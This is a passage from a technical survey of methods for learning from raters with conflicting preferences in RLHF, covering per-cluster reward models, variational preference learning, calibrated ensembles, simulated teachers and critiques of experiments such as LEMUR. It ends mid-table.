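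The problem also shows up in practice. In *Personalized Soups*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) got better results from a single reward model given a description of each preference than from a separate reward model for each. They suspected that the separate models' scores were hard to put on a common scale. Nash welfare doesn't depend on the units of the scores, but it requires a meaningful zero, as the previous section explained.

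### Clustering teachers

Most people give too few labels to train a separate reward model for each person. Aiyer and Shao note that one early Chatbot Arena dataset contained 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. Even with 20 judgements on similar pairs, an estimate of how often a person prefers one kind of response has a standard error of up to 11 percentage points. Pooling 20 judgements from each of 15 like-minded people would bring it below 3 points.

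Park and colleagues propose grouping teachers into clusters and fitting one reward model to each. Their method sorts teachers much as MaxMin-RLHF does, but trains one policy per cluster instead of a single policy for everyone. In their analysis, using more clusters reduces how much each reward model averages over people who disagree, but also leaves it with less data and larger random errors.

In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested learning a separate reward model for each cluster of teachers. They used 30 simulated teachers who judged short clips of walking robots as good or bad, and who gave different weights to three qualities, such as stability and energy use. They first trained a network on unlabelled clips to predict how the robot would move next, which gave all the reward models useful features without using any noisy labels. They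 then alternated between assigning teachers to clusters and refitting the reward models. To keep small clusters stable, they also let teachers outside a cluster have a small influence on its reward model.

The silhouette score measures clustering quality. It runs from −1 to 1 and is high when teachers are close to others in their cluster and far from the nearest other cluster. With 50 labels per teacher and five clusters, the method scored 0.54. The best alternative scored 0.27, even though it had access to the three qualities that the teachers used. The alternative estimated each teacher's preferences separately before grouping them, so errors in the estimates carried over into the clusters. With only two clusters, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.64 and 0.62.

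Policies trained for three or five clusters also had higher mean utility than one pooled policy or a separate policy for each teacher, and they served the worst-off 30% of teachers better. This is evidence for clustering when labels are scarce. Individual reward models should become more competitive as each person provides more labels.

Kim and colleagues give a second reason to keep the number of policies small. In the United States, powered exoskeletons for medical use need software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation, and a manufacturer could hardly do this for every customer's personal policy. Whoever sets the number of clusters also decides how unusual a group must be to get its own policy. Training still pools the labels within each cluster, so members who disagree are still subject to an aggregation rule.

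### Inferring a hidden user variable

Poddar and colleagues' variational preference learning (VPL) represents a user's preferences with a list of numbers, z, instead of fixed clusters. An encoder network takes a few of the user's labelled comparisons and outputs a probability distribution q over z. A single reward model then takes z as an extra input, so it can score the same response differently for different users.

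The two networks train together to maximise

E[log σ(r(preferred, z) − r(rejected, z))] − KL(q(z | labels) ‖ p(z)).

The first term rewards correct predictions of the user's choices. The second keeps the inferred values of z close to a standard distribution p(z), from which the developer can sample values when training a policy. After a new user answers a few questions, the encoder infers z from the answers, and the policy adapts without further training. Choosing the most informative questions let the simulated robots adapt equally well with about half as many answers.

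Poddar and colleagues also tested reward models on text. In one test, two simulated users ranked four kinds of pet and disagreed only about the middle two. In the others, the simulated users judged responses by different qualities, such as helpfulness or honesty, using ratings from the UltraFeedback dataset. The table gives the share of preferences each reward model predicted correctly. One of the models, distributional preference learning (DPL), estimates how much a response's value varies between people.

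| Test | Pooled | DPL | VPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, conflicting pairs only (GPT-2) | 63.3% | 70.6% | 100% |
| Two users (GPT-2) | 49.8% | 49.6% | 74.8% |
| Four users (GPT-2) | 53.5% | 52.9% | 61.5% |
| Two users (Llama-2-7B) | 47.2% | 49.5% | 76.4% |

A pooled reward model gives everyone the same prediction, so it can't do much better than chance on pairs that split users evenly. The researchers removed the UltraFeedback pairs on which all users agreed, so VPL's advantage is larger than it would be on ordinary data. The pooled model was right 94.9% of the time on the full set of pet comparisons, which included those on which both users agreed. VPL still beat the other methods when a quarter of the answers used to identify the user were wrong. These text experiments didn't train chatbots, and all users were simulated because large datasets of real people's conflicting preferences weren't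 available.

The reward model can also learn to ignore z. In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) found that this happens when each user gives few labels and the reward model is flexible enough to fit the data without z. VPL then becomes a single reward model for everyone, although it still appears to be personalised. Kim and Kim created an opposite user for each real one, with every label reversed, and trained the encoder to give the pair mirrored descriptions. This reduced the problem and improved predictions. Developers using VPL should check that changing z changes the scores.

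### An ensemble that votes like the population

Clustering and VPL both need to know which labels came from the same person. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, work with only the share of people who prefer each response in a pair. They train an ensemble, a small set of reward models r₁, …, r_k with weights α₁, …, α_k that add up to 1. Each reward model votes for the response it scores higher. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if the weighted votes match the population's split on every pair, and its calibration error is

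E[(Σ αⱼ · 1[rⱼ(y) > rⱼ(y′)] − P(y ≻ y′))²],

where 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

In the example with responses A, B and C, teachers prefer A to B by 60–40, A to C by 60–40, and B to C by 100–0. A single reward model can't reproduce these splits with any set of Bradley–Terry scores, but an ensemble that gives weight 0.6 to the ranking A, B, C and 0.4 to the ranking B, C, A reproduces them exactly.

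Halpern and colleagues prove that an ensemble whose size is proportional to 1/ε can always keep the error below ε, however many people there are. Unless P = NP, finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general, so they approximate one by fitting the first reward model to the recorded vote shares and each new model to the remaining error, readjusting the weights each time.

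The experiments used ensembles of eight reward models based on Llama-3-8B, trained on four datasets, three with human labels and one with labels from reward models. In many cases, two to four reward models had a lower calibration error on new prompts than any single reward model that always votes for one response could achieve. Gains levelled off at about six models. This benchmark is rather easy to beat, because a single all-or-nothing vote has an error of at least 0.0625 when preferences split 75–25. A standard reward model would be a harder comparison if the developer converted its score gaps into Bradley–Terry probabilities, because it could then predict fractional shares.

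An ensemble can match the vote split on every pair of responses without recovering how people rank them. Suppose people split 50–50 on each pair among responses A, B and C. Half of them might rank the responses A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, so nobody likes B best. Or half might rank them A, C, B and the other half B, C, A, so B is the favourite of half the population. Ensembles representing these two populations would both be perfectly calibrated, but they lead to different policies. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

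### Merging separately trained models

The remaining design combines policies instead of rewards. *Rewarded soups* (2023) showed that a developer can fine-tune copies of one model on different rewards and then average their parameters, the numbers that determine a network's behaviour. Jang and colleagues applied this to personal preferences. With θᵢ as the parameters of the policy trained for preference i, the merged policy has parameters

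θ = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + wₙθₙ.

The researchers used six preferences in three opposed pairs: simple or expert-level, concise or detailed, and friendly or unfriendly. Choosing one from each pair gives eight combinations, but the method needs only six trained policies. In general, n such pairs give 2ⁿ combinations and need 2n policies. When they added two more styles, sassy and sarcastic, they trained two more policies, while the alternative needed retraining on all 16 combinations.

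That alternative was a single policy trained on every combination and given the desired preferences in its prompt. GPT-4 preferred the merged policies to it in 53.0% of decided comparisons, but human judges did so in only 43.8%. Both preferred the merged policies to ordinary RLHF (54.9% and 55.0%). When GPT-4 judged general helpfulness instead of the requested preferences, ordinary RLHF ranked first, so personalisation reduced general helpfulness. Merging therefore looks like a way to get similar results with less training, though averaging parameters is not guaranteed to average behaviour.

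The experiment also left out the hardest conflicts. Each simulated user chose one side of each pair, so the researchers merged "friendly" with "concise" but never with "unfriendly". The results show that merging can combine one person's different requests, but not that it can settle a dispute between two people who want opposite things.

### What remains to be decided

Separate rewards make aggregation unnecessary for some conflicts, but not all. If one person wants short answers and another wants long ones, a separate policy for each can satisfy both without comparing their utilities. Poddar and colleagues aim only to serve each user in this way, not to reconcile users' preferences.

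The developer still has to match policies to people. Halpern and colleagues describe three ways to use an ensemble: show several answers or combine them into one, let each user pick a policy, or draw a policy at random according to the weights. A random draw, much like random dictatorship, gives each view its share of the answers, but those answers don't necessarily go to the people who hold that view. If 60% of users want one policy and 40% want another, a random draw gives users the policy they want only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), compared with 60% if the developer always uses the majority's policy.

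It may also be unclear whose preferences count. A parent and a child may want different things from a homework tutor, and a company may want different things from its chatbot than its customers do. Some choices can't be personalised. Poddar and colleagues motivate VPL with a robot that puts dishes away where its user likes them, but if two people share the kitchen, each plate can go in only one place. People who never use a system can have a stake too, such as the target of a harassing message that a user asks a chatbot to write.

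One reply is to personalise private matters, such as tone, and use a common rule for everything else. This reduces the number of collective decisions, but someone still has to decide which matters are private, and people disagree about that. Political answers could count as private because each user reads their own, or as public because millions of tailored answers might reinforce people's existing views. Halpern and colleagues limit the size of their ensembles partly to avoid such echo chambers. They also accept that on highly contested issues a neutral answer or a refusal may be better than reflecting the population's opinions.

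Another reply is that users can set the weights themselves. That works for a personal assistant, but the two people in the kitchen may choose different weights, and the robot then needs a rule for combining them.

A stronger defence is that separate rewards make the remaining aggregation explicit. A developer can publish the weights, calculate who gains and loses from them, and change them in response to complaints. Pooled training offers no such record, and it automatically gives more weight to groups that supply more labels. The developer would still need to publish how it scaled the rewards, since equal weights on raw rewards favour the teachers who answer most consistently.

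## How is a simulated teacher built?

A scripted teacher is a program that computes its labels from the task's true reward function, which is hidden from the learning system. The simplest version, which Christiano and colleagues used, adds up the reward in each of two segments (short stretches of behaviour) and picks the one with the higher total. When two segments from an Atari game both had zero reward, which was fairly common in games where points are rare, the program labelled them equal.

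This design assumes that a segment's value is the sum of the values of its moments. But someone who saw a robot pick up a key will judge its arrival at a locked door differently from someone who saw only the arrival. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) relaxes this assumption by using scripted teachers whose reward depends on earlier events that aren't visible in the current state.

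### Fixed preference weights

To simulate people who disagree, researchers give each teacher a different reward function. The usual method splits the task's reward into several objectives and gives teacher j a fixed list of preference weights, ωⱼ. The teacher's utility for a segment is then

uⱼ = ωⱼ · R,

where R lists the segment's total reward on each objective. Suppose a robot can walk fast, slowly or at a middling pace, and two teachers care about speed and energy economy. Teacher 1 gives them weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and Teacher 2 does the reverse.

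| Segment | Speed | Economy | Teacher 1's utility | Teacher 2's utility | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Slow | 3 | 8 | 4.25 | 6.75 | 5.5 |
| Middle | 7 | 6 | 6.75 | 6.25 | 6.5 |

Teacher 1 ranks the segments fast, middle, slow, and Teacher 2 ranks them in the opposite order. If neither makes errors, their pooled labels split 50–50 on every pair, and a reward model fitted to them scores all three segments equally. The middle segment has the highest average utility, but this can't be inferred from the labels.

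The result changes if the teachers choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, picking A over B with probability σ(uⱼ(A) − uⱼ(B)). Teacher 1 then picks middle over fast 22% of the time and Teacher 2 does so 90% of the time, so middle wins 56% of their pooled comparisons with fast. It wins 65% of those with slow. Middle now has the highest fitted reward, about 0.35 above fast. Although that gap is small, a policy that starts out equally likely to walk in each way and trains with a drift penalty of β = 0.05 will end up choosing middle 99.9% of the time. With error-free labels, it would have kept choosing each one a third of the time.

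The teachers' values are the same in both cases, so the designer's choice of noise determines what pooled training learns. Noise helps here because, as before, the rate of mistakes depends on how strongly a teacher prefers one option to the other. Each teacher is closer to indifferent between middle and their favourite than between middle and their least favourite, so they mistakenly choose middle over their favourite more often than their least favourite over middle. Too little or too much noise makes this effect hard to detect. If η multiplies the utility gaps, as in earlier sections, middle beats fast only 50.1% of the time at η = 5 and 51.2% at η = 0.1. At η = 0.1, the researcher would need about 6,500 labels on that pair to tell the result apart from an even split, compared with about 250 at η = 1.

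The choice of teachers also affects the result. A teacher who gives speed a weight between 0.33 and 0.57 likes middle best. Adding a third teacher with equal weights, who would therefore prefer middle, would make it beat both rivals by two votes to one, even without noise.

*LEMUR* uses this type of teacher. In its simulated cheetah task, one teacher gives forward speed a weight of 0.6 and low effort a weight of 0.4, and the other does the reverse. A harder version uses weights of 0.9 and 0.1. These weights are meaningful only relative to the units of each objective. If economy in the example were measured in units a tenth as large, its values would be ten times higher, and even Teacher 1 would prefer slow to fast.

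Verbal descriptions of the teachers can also be misleading. In *LEMUR*'s moon-landing task, both teachers give the landing a weight of 0.05 and fuel a total weight of 0.35, and they differ only in which engine's fuel they want to save. But the text describes one teacher as wanting precise landings and the other as wanting to save fuel.

*LEMUR* also varies the weights slightly by drawing new ones for each comparison, centred on the teacher's profile. A teacher whose weight on speed averages 0.6 therefore gives it less than 0.5 in about 13% of comparisons. The learning system receives these weights along with the label, which helps it learn the separate objectives. Human raters could hardly report the exact weights behind each choice, but *LEMUR* also includes a version that learns without them.

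### Departures from the ideal teacher

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, argued that tests with perfectly rational teachers are unrealistic, and built a benchmark around a scripted teacher with five adjustable flaws. Given segments A and B, each H steps long, the program follows four steps:

1. It skips the question if both segments are poor, meaning that the higher of the two total rewards is below a threshold δ_skip.
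2. It declares a tie if the totals differ by less than a threshold δ_equal. Training counts a tie as half a vote for each segment.
3. Otherwise it picks A with probability σ(η[V(A) − V(B)]), where V = Σ γ^(H−t) r_t and r_t is the reward at step t.
4. It reverses the answer with probability ε.

As before, a higher η means more reliable choices, and the ideal teacher has an infinite η. Setting the constant γ below 1 makes the teacher short-sighted by giving earlier steps less weight. At γ = 0.9, the last 10 steps of a 50-step segment carry 65% of the weight. The teacher would prefer a robot that stumbles for 40 steps and then walks well for 10 over one that walks well for 40 and then stumbles for 10.

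Randomness and mistakes produce different patterns of error. With η = 1, a teacher picks the worse segment 48% of the time when the rewards differ by 0.1 but only 0.7% of the time when they differ by 5. A teacher with ε = 0.1 and no other flaw is wrong 10% of the time in both cases. Christiano and colleagues built half that error rate into their reward model, since they assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time and half of those answers would be right by luck.

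Lee and colleagues tested six teachers: the ideal one and five with a single flaw each, so that they could measure each flaw's effect separately. The random teacher had η = 1, the short-sighted one γ = 0.9 and the mistaken one ε = 0.1. For skips and ties, a fixed threshold would have meant different things in different tasks because rewards come on different scales. They therefore used

δ = 0.1 · (H/T) · (average total reward of the current policy over an episode),

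where T is the length of an episode. This is a tenth of what the current policy earns in an average segment, so the teacher's standards rise as the policy improves. They didn't rescale η in the same way, so η = 1 produces much more randomness in a task with small rewards than in one with large rewards.

These settings affect pooled labels differently, as seen when both teachers in the walking example have the same flaw. In the table, a tie counts as half a vote.

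| Flaw in both teachers | Middle beats fast | Middle beats slow | Fast beats slow | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% | All equal |
| Randomness, η = 1 | 56% | 65% | 52% | Middle |
| Mistakes, ε = 0.1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | All equal |
| Ties below a gap of 1 | 50% | 75% | 50% | Middle |
| Skips below a total of 6.5 | 0% | 50% | 50% | Fast |

Mistakes at a constant rate affect both teachers' votes equally and leave the split unchanged. Ties favour middle because Teacher 2 barely prefers slow to middle. Skips lower middle's reward because Teacher 2 finds both fast and middle unsatisfactory and skips that pair. Teacher 1 alone then decides it, and middle ends up with the lowest reward. Researchers who use conflicting teachers therefore need to report the type of noise as well as the share of wrong labels.

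Later studies often keep only one of the flaws. In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) used the mistaken teacher because it had been especially damaging in Lee and colleagues' tests, and they reasoned that a method able to handle the hardest problem should adapt easily to simpler ones. That may not hold for teachers with opposed values. Their method discards labels that strongly disagree with the reward model's predictions and reverses those that disagree most. This makes sense if all such labels are mistakes, but a minority's honest labels could disagree with the predictions just as strongly.

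The random teacher also gives the learner an advantage. With η = 1 and γ = 1, it chooses exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, so a reward model trained on its labels makes the correct assumptions about the teacher's errors. Adding the other flaws tests how well the learner does when those assumptions are wrong.

### Teachers of varying skill

Xue, An and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, simulated a crowd of careful and careless raters by giving Lee and colleagues' program different settings for each of 100 annotators. They drew η from 1, 5 and infinity, γ from the range 0.8 to 1, and both ε and the tie threshold from the range 0 to 0.2. Every annotator was equally likely to receive each question.

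Despite the paper's title, all 100 annotators share one true reward function, so they differ in skill but not in values. Every question has a correct answer, and the researchers could measure success by the reward the policy earned. This design suits the study of unreliable crowds, but success on it shows only that a method can recover a shared goal.

Collecting more labels from such a crowd averages out some errors but not others. Random choices and reversed answers don't systematically favour either segment, so the better segment still wins most comparisons. But short-sightedness biases almost all annotators in the same direction. An annotator with γ = 0.8 gives the last 10 of 50 steps 89% of the weight, so a large crowd of such annotators would agree on the wrong answer whenever a good segment ended badly.

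Each annotator's settings also stay the same for every question. Real skill can vary between parts of a task, as Daniels-Koch and Freedman stressed.

### Groups with programmed tastes

A larger population with opposed values needs many sets of preference weights. One example is the 30 simulated users whom Kim and colleagues sorted into clusters. A program first scored every segment from 0 to 1 on three qualities. For two of the robots, these were energy efficiency, stable posture and a regular gait. For the other two, they were stable posture, a consistent direction and a speed near the target. Each user had three weights, one for each quality, that added up to 1, and labelled a segment good if its weighted score was above 0.5.

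Good-or-bad labels carry different information from comparisons. If the two teachers in the walking example labelled a segment good when its utility exceeded 5, both would approve of middle and each would approve of only one other segment. Middle would then have the most approvals in the pooled labels, even without noise. With a threshold of 7, the only approval would be Teacher 1's for fast. The threshold is therefore another setting that can determine the outcome before training starts.

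To make the users more realistic, Kim and colleagues adapted all five of Lee and colleagues' flaws to single segments. The program applied one of the five, picked at random, to each label. The flaws changed 16% of the labels at one noise level and 28% at the other. In the adapted version of the random flaw, the program labels a segment good with probability σ(η[score − 0.5]). The effect of η again depends heavily on the scale of the scores. Scores here run only from 0 to 1, so at η = 1 even a perfect segment gets a good label just 62% of the time.

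The program draws a flaw separately for each label, so no user is consistently careless or short-sighted, and the noise is unrelated to taste. In a real population the two could be correlated, for example if older users preferred a slower robot and also found the clips harder to see. A method that gave less weight to noisy raters would then also give less weight to the tastes those raters share, and experiments of this design can't reveal that.

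Text needs a different kind of scoring rule. The rule can be very simple, like the preferences about length that Shirali and colleagues programmed. But few of the qualities people disagree about in a chatbot's answers are as easy to compute as length.

### Persona simulators

A language model can judge text without an explicit formula. In a persona simulator, the designer gives the model a description of a rater and the text to be judged, and asks it to answer as that rater would. The description can state a preference directly, as Chakraborty and colleagues did when they had GPT-4 play their groups of raters, or it can describe a person's background and leave the model to infer the preference.

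Sarumi, Welch and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum*, simulated annotators using descriptions of their backgrounds. They had Meta's Llama2-13B label two existing datasets that include some demographic details about their human annotators. In one, three Muslims or immigrants and three people with a Western background had labelled hate speech in 1,120 tweets about Brexit and immigration. In the other, eight experts in gender studies had labelled abuse in about 4,000 conversations with chatbots.

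One version of the prompt described an individual, such as a white British woman called Olivia, and the other described a group. The model had to reply with only a 0 or a 1. All eight personas labelled every conversation, whereas the original experts had supplied about three labels per conversation. Persona simulators are attractive partly because they can fill such gaps, but the personas' labels varied less than the human ones.

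The model's temperature T controls how randomly it picks words and plays a similar role to η. If the model can answer only 1 or 0, it picks 1 with probability σ(g/T), where g is its internal score for 1 minus its score for 0. So 1/T takes the place of η, and at temperature 0 the model gives the same answer every time. But g comes from the network, and nobody knows how it relates to what the described person would value.

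The wording of the prompt is also part of the teacher. One prompt in Sarumi and colleagues' study asked whether a tweet expressed hate towards Brexit, while the human annotators had looked for hate speech in tweets about Brexit. A persona and a person could therefore disagree because of the question rather than the persona. All the personas also run on the same network, so they may share its systematic errors. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) uses a pool of simulated annotators and compares their variance with that of people.

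### What the designs take for granted

The table lists what each design fixes in advance.

| Design | Preference weights | Objectives | Errors | Change over time | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One scripted teacher with flaws | One fixed reward | Known | Independent | Only the skip and tie thresholds | None |
| Fixed preference weights, as in *LEMUR* | Fixed on average | Known | None, or independent reversals | None | None |
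| Varying skill | One reward shared by all | Known | Independent, at a fixed rate for each annotator | None | None |
| Programmed groups | Fixed for each user | Known | Independent and unrelated to taste | None | None |
| Personas | Unknown, from a fixed description | Unknown | Probably shared | None | None |

Researchers can measure success exactly when the teachers are scripted. Lee and colleagues divide the true reward a policy earns by the true reward the same kind of learner earns when trained on that reward directly, so a score of 0.8 means that the policy trained on labels earned 20% less true reward. With several teachers, the designer also writes all their utilities in the same unit so that they can be compared. This is only a convention, and it doesn't help researchers compare the utilities of real raters.

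Researchers can also change one factor while holding the others constant, for example by moving two teachers' weights further apart without changing the robot or the number of labels. Simulation also makes it practical to collect many labels. By default, *LEMUR* asks each teacher 3,900 questions in a single training run. Its human teachers took just under half an hour to answer 200, so at that pace one run would take each of them nearly ten hours. The simulated experiments repeat every run five times.

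Persona simulators are also inexpensive, but they have no true utility from which to calculate exactly how well a policy satisfies a persona. Researchers have to query the simulator again to find out. If the simulator misrepresents the people it simulates, the same error affects both training and testing.

Each assumption also rules out some questions. If the designer lists the objectives in advance, an experiment can't reveal that raters care about something else, such as how noisy the robot is. Fixed weights assume that people always trade one objective for another at the same rate. Someone might instead insist on an economy of at least 5 and, once that is met, care only about speed. No fixed weights describe this person, because their priority switches entirely from economy to speed when economy reaches 5.

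Assuming that teachers err independently can make extra labels look more useful than they are. If three teachers each err independently 10% of the time, their majority is right 97% of the time. If the same features of a segment always mislead all three together, the majority is right only 90% of the time, and adding more teachers doesn't help. The broken web addresses that misled Bai and colleagues' crowd workers may have caused such shared errors.

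Scripted teachers don't tire or change their minds. In real interactive training, the policy improves during a session, so fatigue would add errors mainly to comparisons between good segments, where the differences are already subtle. A rater may also start to judge the system by different criteria after learning what it can do, so that the same rater's early and late labels conflict.

Simulated teachers also answer each question at face value, while human teachers sometimes try to steer the training. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) reports that people tried to shape the reward by favouring behaviour they expected to help the agent learn, even if it didn't score points. Raters with opposed values may also exaggerate for the strategic reasons discussed earlier.

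A designer could program any of these behaviours, for instance by raising ε over a session to simulate fatigue, or by making a teacher exaggerate to simulate dishonesty. The experiment would then measure how well a method handles the programmed amount. Only data from real raters can show how large those amounts should be, or how much of people's disagreement comes from opposed values.

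## What have experiments with opposed simulated teachers found?

In experiments with simulated teachers, a learner generally predicts opposed teachers' choices better when it keeps their labels separate. Pooling the labels harmed the finished policy more in some experiments than in others. In one, the policy learned almost nothing, while in others it served the majority reasonably well. Much of the difference comes from how researchers define conflict and score the result.

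### One reward model per teacher

*LEMUR*, published in July 2026, is the fullest test of separate reward models on simulated robots. Its main experiments use two scripted teachers with different preference weights, and training has three stages.

At first the robot explores without feedback. It earns an artificial reward for reaching states far from those it has already visited, which fills a memory with varied behaviour. The teachers then compare pairs of 50-step segments from this memory, and a separate reward model learns from each teacher's labels. Finally, six policies train at the same time. Policy i maximises

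wᵢ r_A + (1 − wᵢ) r_B,

where r_A and r_B are the learned rewards for teachers A and B. The weights wᵢ start out evenly spread between the two teachers and shift during training.

The last two stages alternate. All six policies store their experience in one shared memory, so a policy that favours Teacher A can learn from what a policy that favours Teacher B has tried. Whenever new labels change the reward models, the program recalculates the reward for every stored step so that the policies don't learn from out-of-date rewards.

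Even late in training, the teachers compare only segments from the exploration stage, so the reward models get no labels on the skilled movements that the policies develop later. Christiano and colleagues' Pong agent failed under similar conditions, but these policies still learned well.

The four tasks are landing a spacecraft, making a one-legged robot hop, making a two-legged "cheetah" run, and closing a drawer with a robot arm. The researchers compared their method with five others and with an "oracle" version trained on the teachers' true utilities.

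| Method | How it combines the teachers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | One reward model for all labels, one policy | Flat learning curves |
| Averaged | One reward model per teacher, one policy trained on the mean | Flat learning curves |
| MORAL | Rewards inferred from expert demonstrations, one policy | Early progress on the lander and hopper, later lost on the hopper |
| FPbRL | One policy trained with generalised Gini weights | Fair returns on the drawer task, but it didn't close the drawer |
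| PbMORL | One reward model for all labels that takes preference weights into account, six policies | Better than pooling or averaging |

*LEMUR*'s method came closest to the oracle on all four tasks. Its lead over PbMORL was clearest on the hopper. Hypervolume is the size of the region of outcomes that a set of policies matches or beats. On the hopper, it was 3.67 million for *LEMUR*'s separate reward models and 2.27 million for PbMORL. On the other three tasks, the two methods were within one standard deviation of each other.

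The reward models show a similar pattern. On the hopper, the rank correlation between learned rewards and the teachers' true utilities was 0.95 with separate models and 0.51 with PbMORL, but on the cheetah the figures were 0.71 and 0.70. The researchers attribute PbMORL's lower correlation to averaging over conflicting labels. But PbMORL's reward model estimates each objective separately and uses the weights behind each label. Two teachers who apply different known weights to the same speed and effort don't contradict each other, so one model could in principle fit both, and the gap on the hopper may have another cause.

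On the cheetah task, the researchers varied the share of reversed labels and the numbers of questions and teachers. The method's performance held up reasonably well with up to 15% of the labels reversed, while PbMORL's got worse. Increasing the number of questions per teacher from 260 to 5,200 made learning better and faster, but 260 were enough for adequate policies. With three or four teachers, the method still tracked the oracle closely.

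### How opposed are the teachers?

In the standard cheetah task, Teacher A slightly favours speed and Teacher B low effort, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The researchers increased the conflict by changing the weights to 0.75 and 0.25, and then to 0.9 and 0.1. They rescaled returns so that a random policy scored 0 and the oracle 1, and the method scored above 0.9 for both teachers at every level of conflict. On the hopper, it earned 81–87% of the oracle's return at the standard level and 86–97% at a harder one.

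These weights make the conflict look larger than it is, as another of the paper's experiments reveals. The researchers trained one policy for each teacher from the same starting parameters, then merged the two by averaging their parameters. An 80–20 merger in Teacher A's favour earned 2,332 by A's utility and 1,485 by B's. If S is the total speed reward and E is the total effort penalty, then

0.6S − 0.4E = 2,332 and 0.4S − 0.6E = 1,485,

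so S is about 4,025 and E about 208. Speed contributes far more to both teachers' utilities than effort does, so even the "energy-saving" teacher mostly wants the robot to run fast. With weights of 0.1 on speed and 0.9 on effort, Teacher B would still rank the five merged policies in the same order as Teacher A. A policy trained specifically for those weights might move quite differently, but the standard task is a mild conflict.

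The merging experiment is also relevant to the parameter averaging described earlier for language models. Merging the robot policies with equal weights earned only 820 for Teacher A and 498 for Teacher B. The researchers suggest that merging works only when the models stay in a connected region of parameter space, as copies fine-tuned from one pretrained model may. These robot policies shared only their starting parameters.

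### Did averaging cause the flat curves?

The researchers took the flat curves as evidence that collapsing conflicting feedback into one number degrades performance. But a robot that maximised the average of the two cheetah teachers' utilities would serve both teachers well. The average weights speed and effort equally, and a robot maximising it would run, which suits both teachers because they care mainly about speed.

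Two variants of the method show that optimising one combined objective can work, since both earned about as much as the standard method. In one, every training update used new random weights, so over time all six policies pursued roughly the average. In the other, all six maximised a single generalised Gini objective.

The shared memory may explain part of the difference. Removing it hurt performance more than removing relabelling or the exploration stage did, and the pooled and averaged baselines each had only one policy, with no others to learn from. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the merging experiment also trained single policies, and the 80–20 merger could hardly have run so well unless those policies had learned to run. The reason these two baselines failed is not clear from their flat curves.

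The comparison with FPbRL has a similar weakness. On the robot tasks, FPbRL used PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that doesn't reuse old experience. The researchers' own method also learned far more slowly when they ran it with PPO.

### Credit for the best of six policies

*LEMUR* scores each teacher by whichever of the six policies serves that teacher best, so the two teachers' scores can come from different policies. This makes sense if each person can choose a policy, but it also rewards policies that specialize in one teacher. In the earlier example where response X suits one teacher and Y the other, a set with one policy for each response would score 1 for each teacher, though no single policy could give both more than 0.5. If two people share one robot, the best-of-six score overstates how well a single policy can serve them both.

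The paper scores a single compromise on the cheetah, using the generalised Gini rule with a weight of two-thirds on the worse-off teacher. The best run from the separate reward models scored 4,886, against 3,313 for PbMORL. This comparison omits the pooled and averaged baselines. The score is also a poor test of fairness, because Teacher B gives speed less weight and so has the lower utility whenever the robot runs forward. The rule then reduces to a fixed weighted sum, 0.47S − 0.53E, which mostly rewards speed.

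Each question also comes with slightly varied weights, which a scripted teacher can follow but a person probably can't. The basic method doesn't depend on these weights. A version that learns without them, by fitting an ordinary ensemble of reward models to each teacher's labels, still improved steadily for both teachers, although using the weights gave higher and more consistent returns.

Two of the authors also acted as teachers on the cheetah task. One was told to prefer fast running and the other calm, low-effort movement, and each gave 200 labels over eight sessions. The policy trained only on the first teacher's labels took long, bounding strides, while the policy trained only on the second's crouched and covered less ground. The researchers describe a policy trained on both sets of labels as balanced, but they report no measure of how well it satisfied either person. The pilot shows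 that the system can learn from human labels, but it doesn't test ordinary disagreement, because the teachers knew the method and followed assigned preferences.

### Three tastes in writing

Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, simulated a conflict over text among 60 raters, divided equally into three groups that preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. The raters made 971 comparisons across 20 prompts and followed their group's preference 80–85% of the time.

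The researchers converted the responses into numerical representations and, for each rater, averaged the representations of the responses that rater preferred. They sorted the raters into three clusters using these averages and the length of the responses, then fitted a simple reward model to each cluster. The clusters matched the true groups only moderately, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.44 (0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match). The table gives the share of choices each approach predicted correctly.

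| Raters | Pooled reward model | Separate reward models |
|---|---|---|
| All | 46.9% | 67.9% |
| Group called the majority | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| First group called a minority | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Second group called a minority | 40.3% | 73.1% |

The 21-point overall gain is strong evidence that separating these labels helped, even with imperfect clusters. But the three groups were the same size, so the experiment doesn't show a majority dominating a minority, as Gopinadh and colleagues conclude it does.

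The pooled reward model's accuracy of 46.9% is also odd, because a model that had learned the most popular style should score above 50%. The test set contained roughly 240 comparisons, so 46.9% is within sampling error of guessing, and the pooled model seems to have learned little about anyone's taste.

Separation also narrowed the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 points. With only about 80 test comparisons per group, that change could easily be due to chance. The researchers did not train a policy, so the effect on a chatbot's answers is unknown.

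### Conflict as reversed labels

*The Human Factor* (Páez Franco, 2024), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, measured how performance falls as conflicting feedback increases. The simulated teacher had one true reward, and the program reversed the teacher's preferences with a probability of 0%, 25%, 40%, 50%, 75% or 100%. The tasks were balancing a pendulum, landing a spacecraft and making a two-legged robot walk.

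A short calculation shows what to expect. If P is the share of labels favouring the better segment and p is the chance of reversal, the new share P′ satisfies

P′ − ½ = (1 − 2p)(P − ½).

The margin shrinks to 1 − 2p times its original size. For closely matched segments, the number of labels needed to detect the better one grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2p)².

| Labels reversed | Margin that remains | Labels needed |
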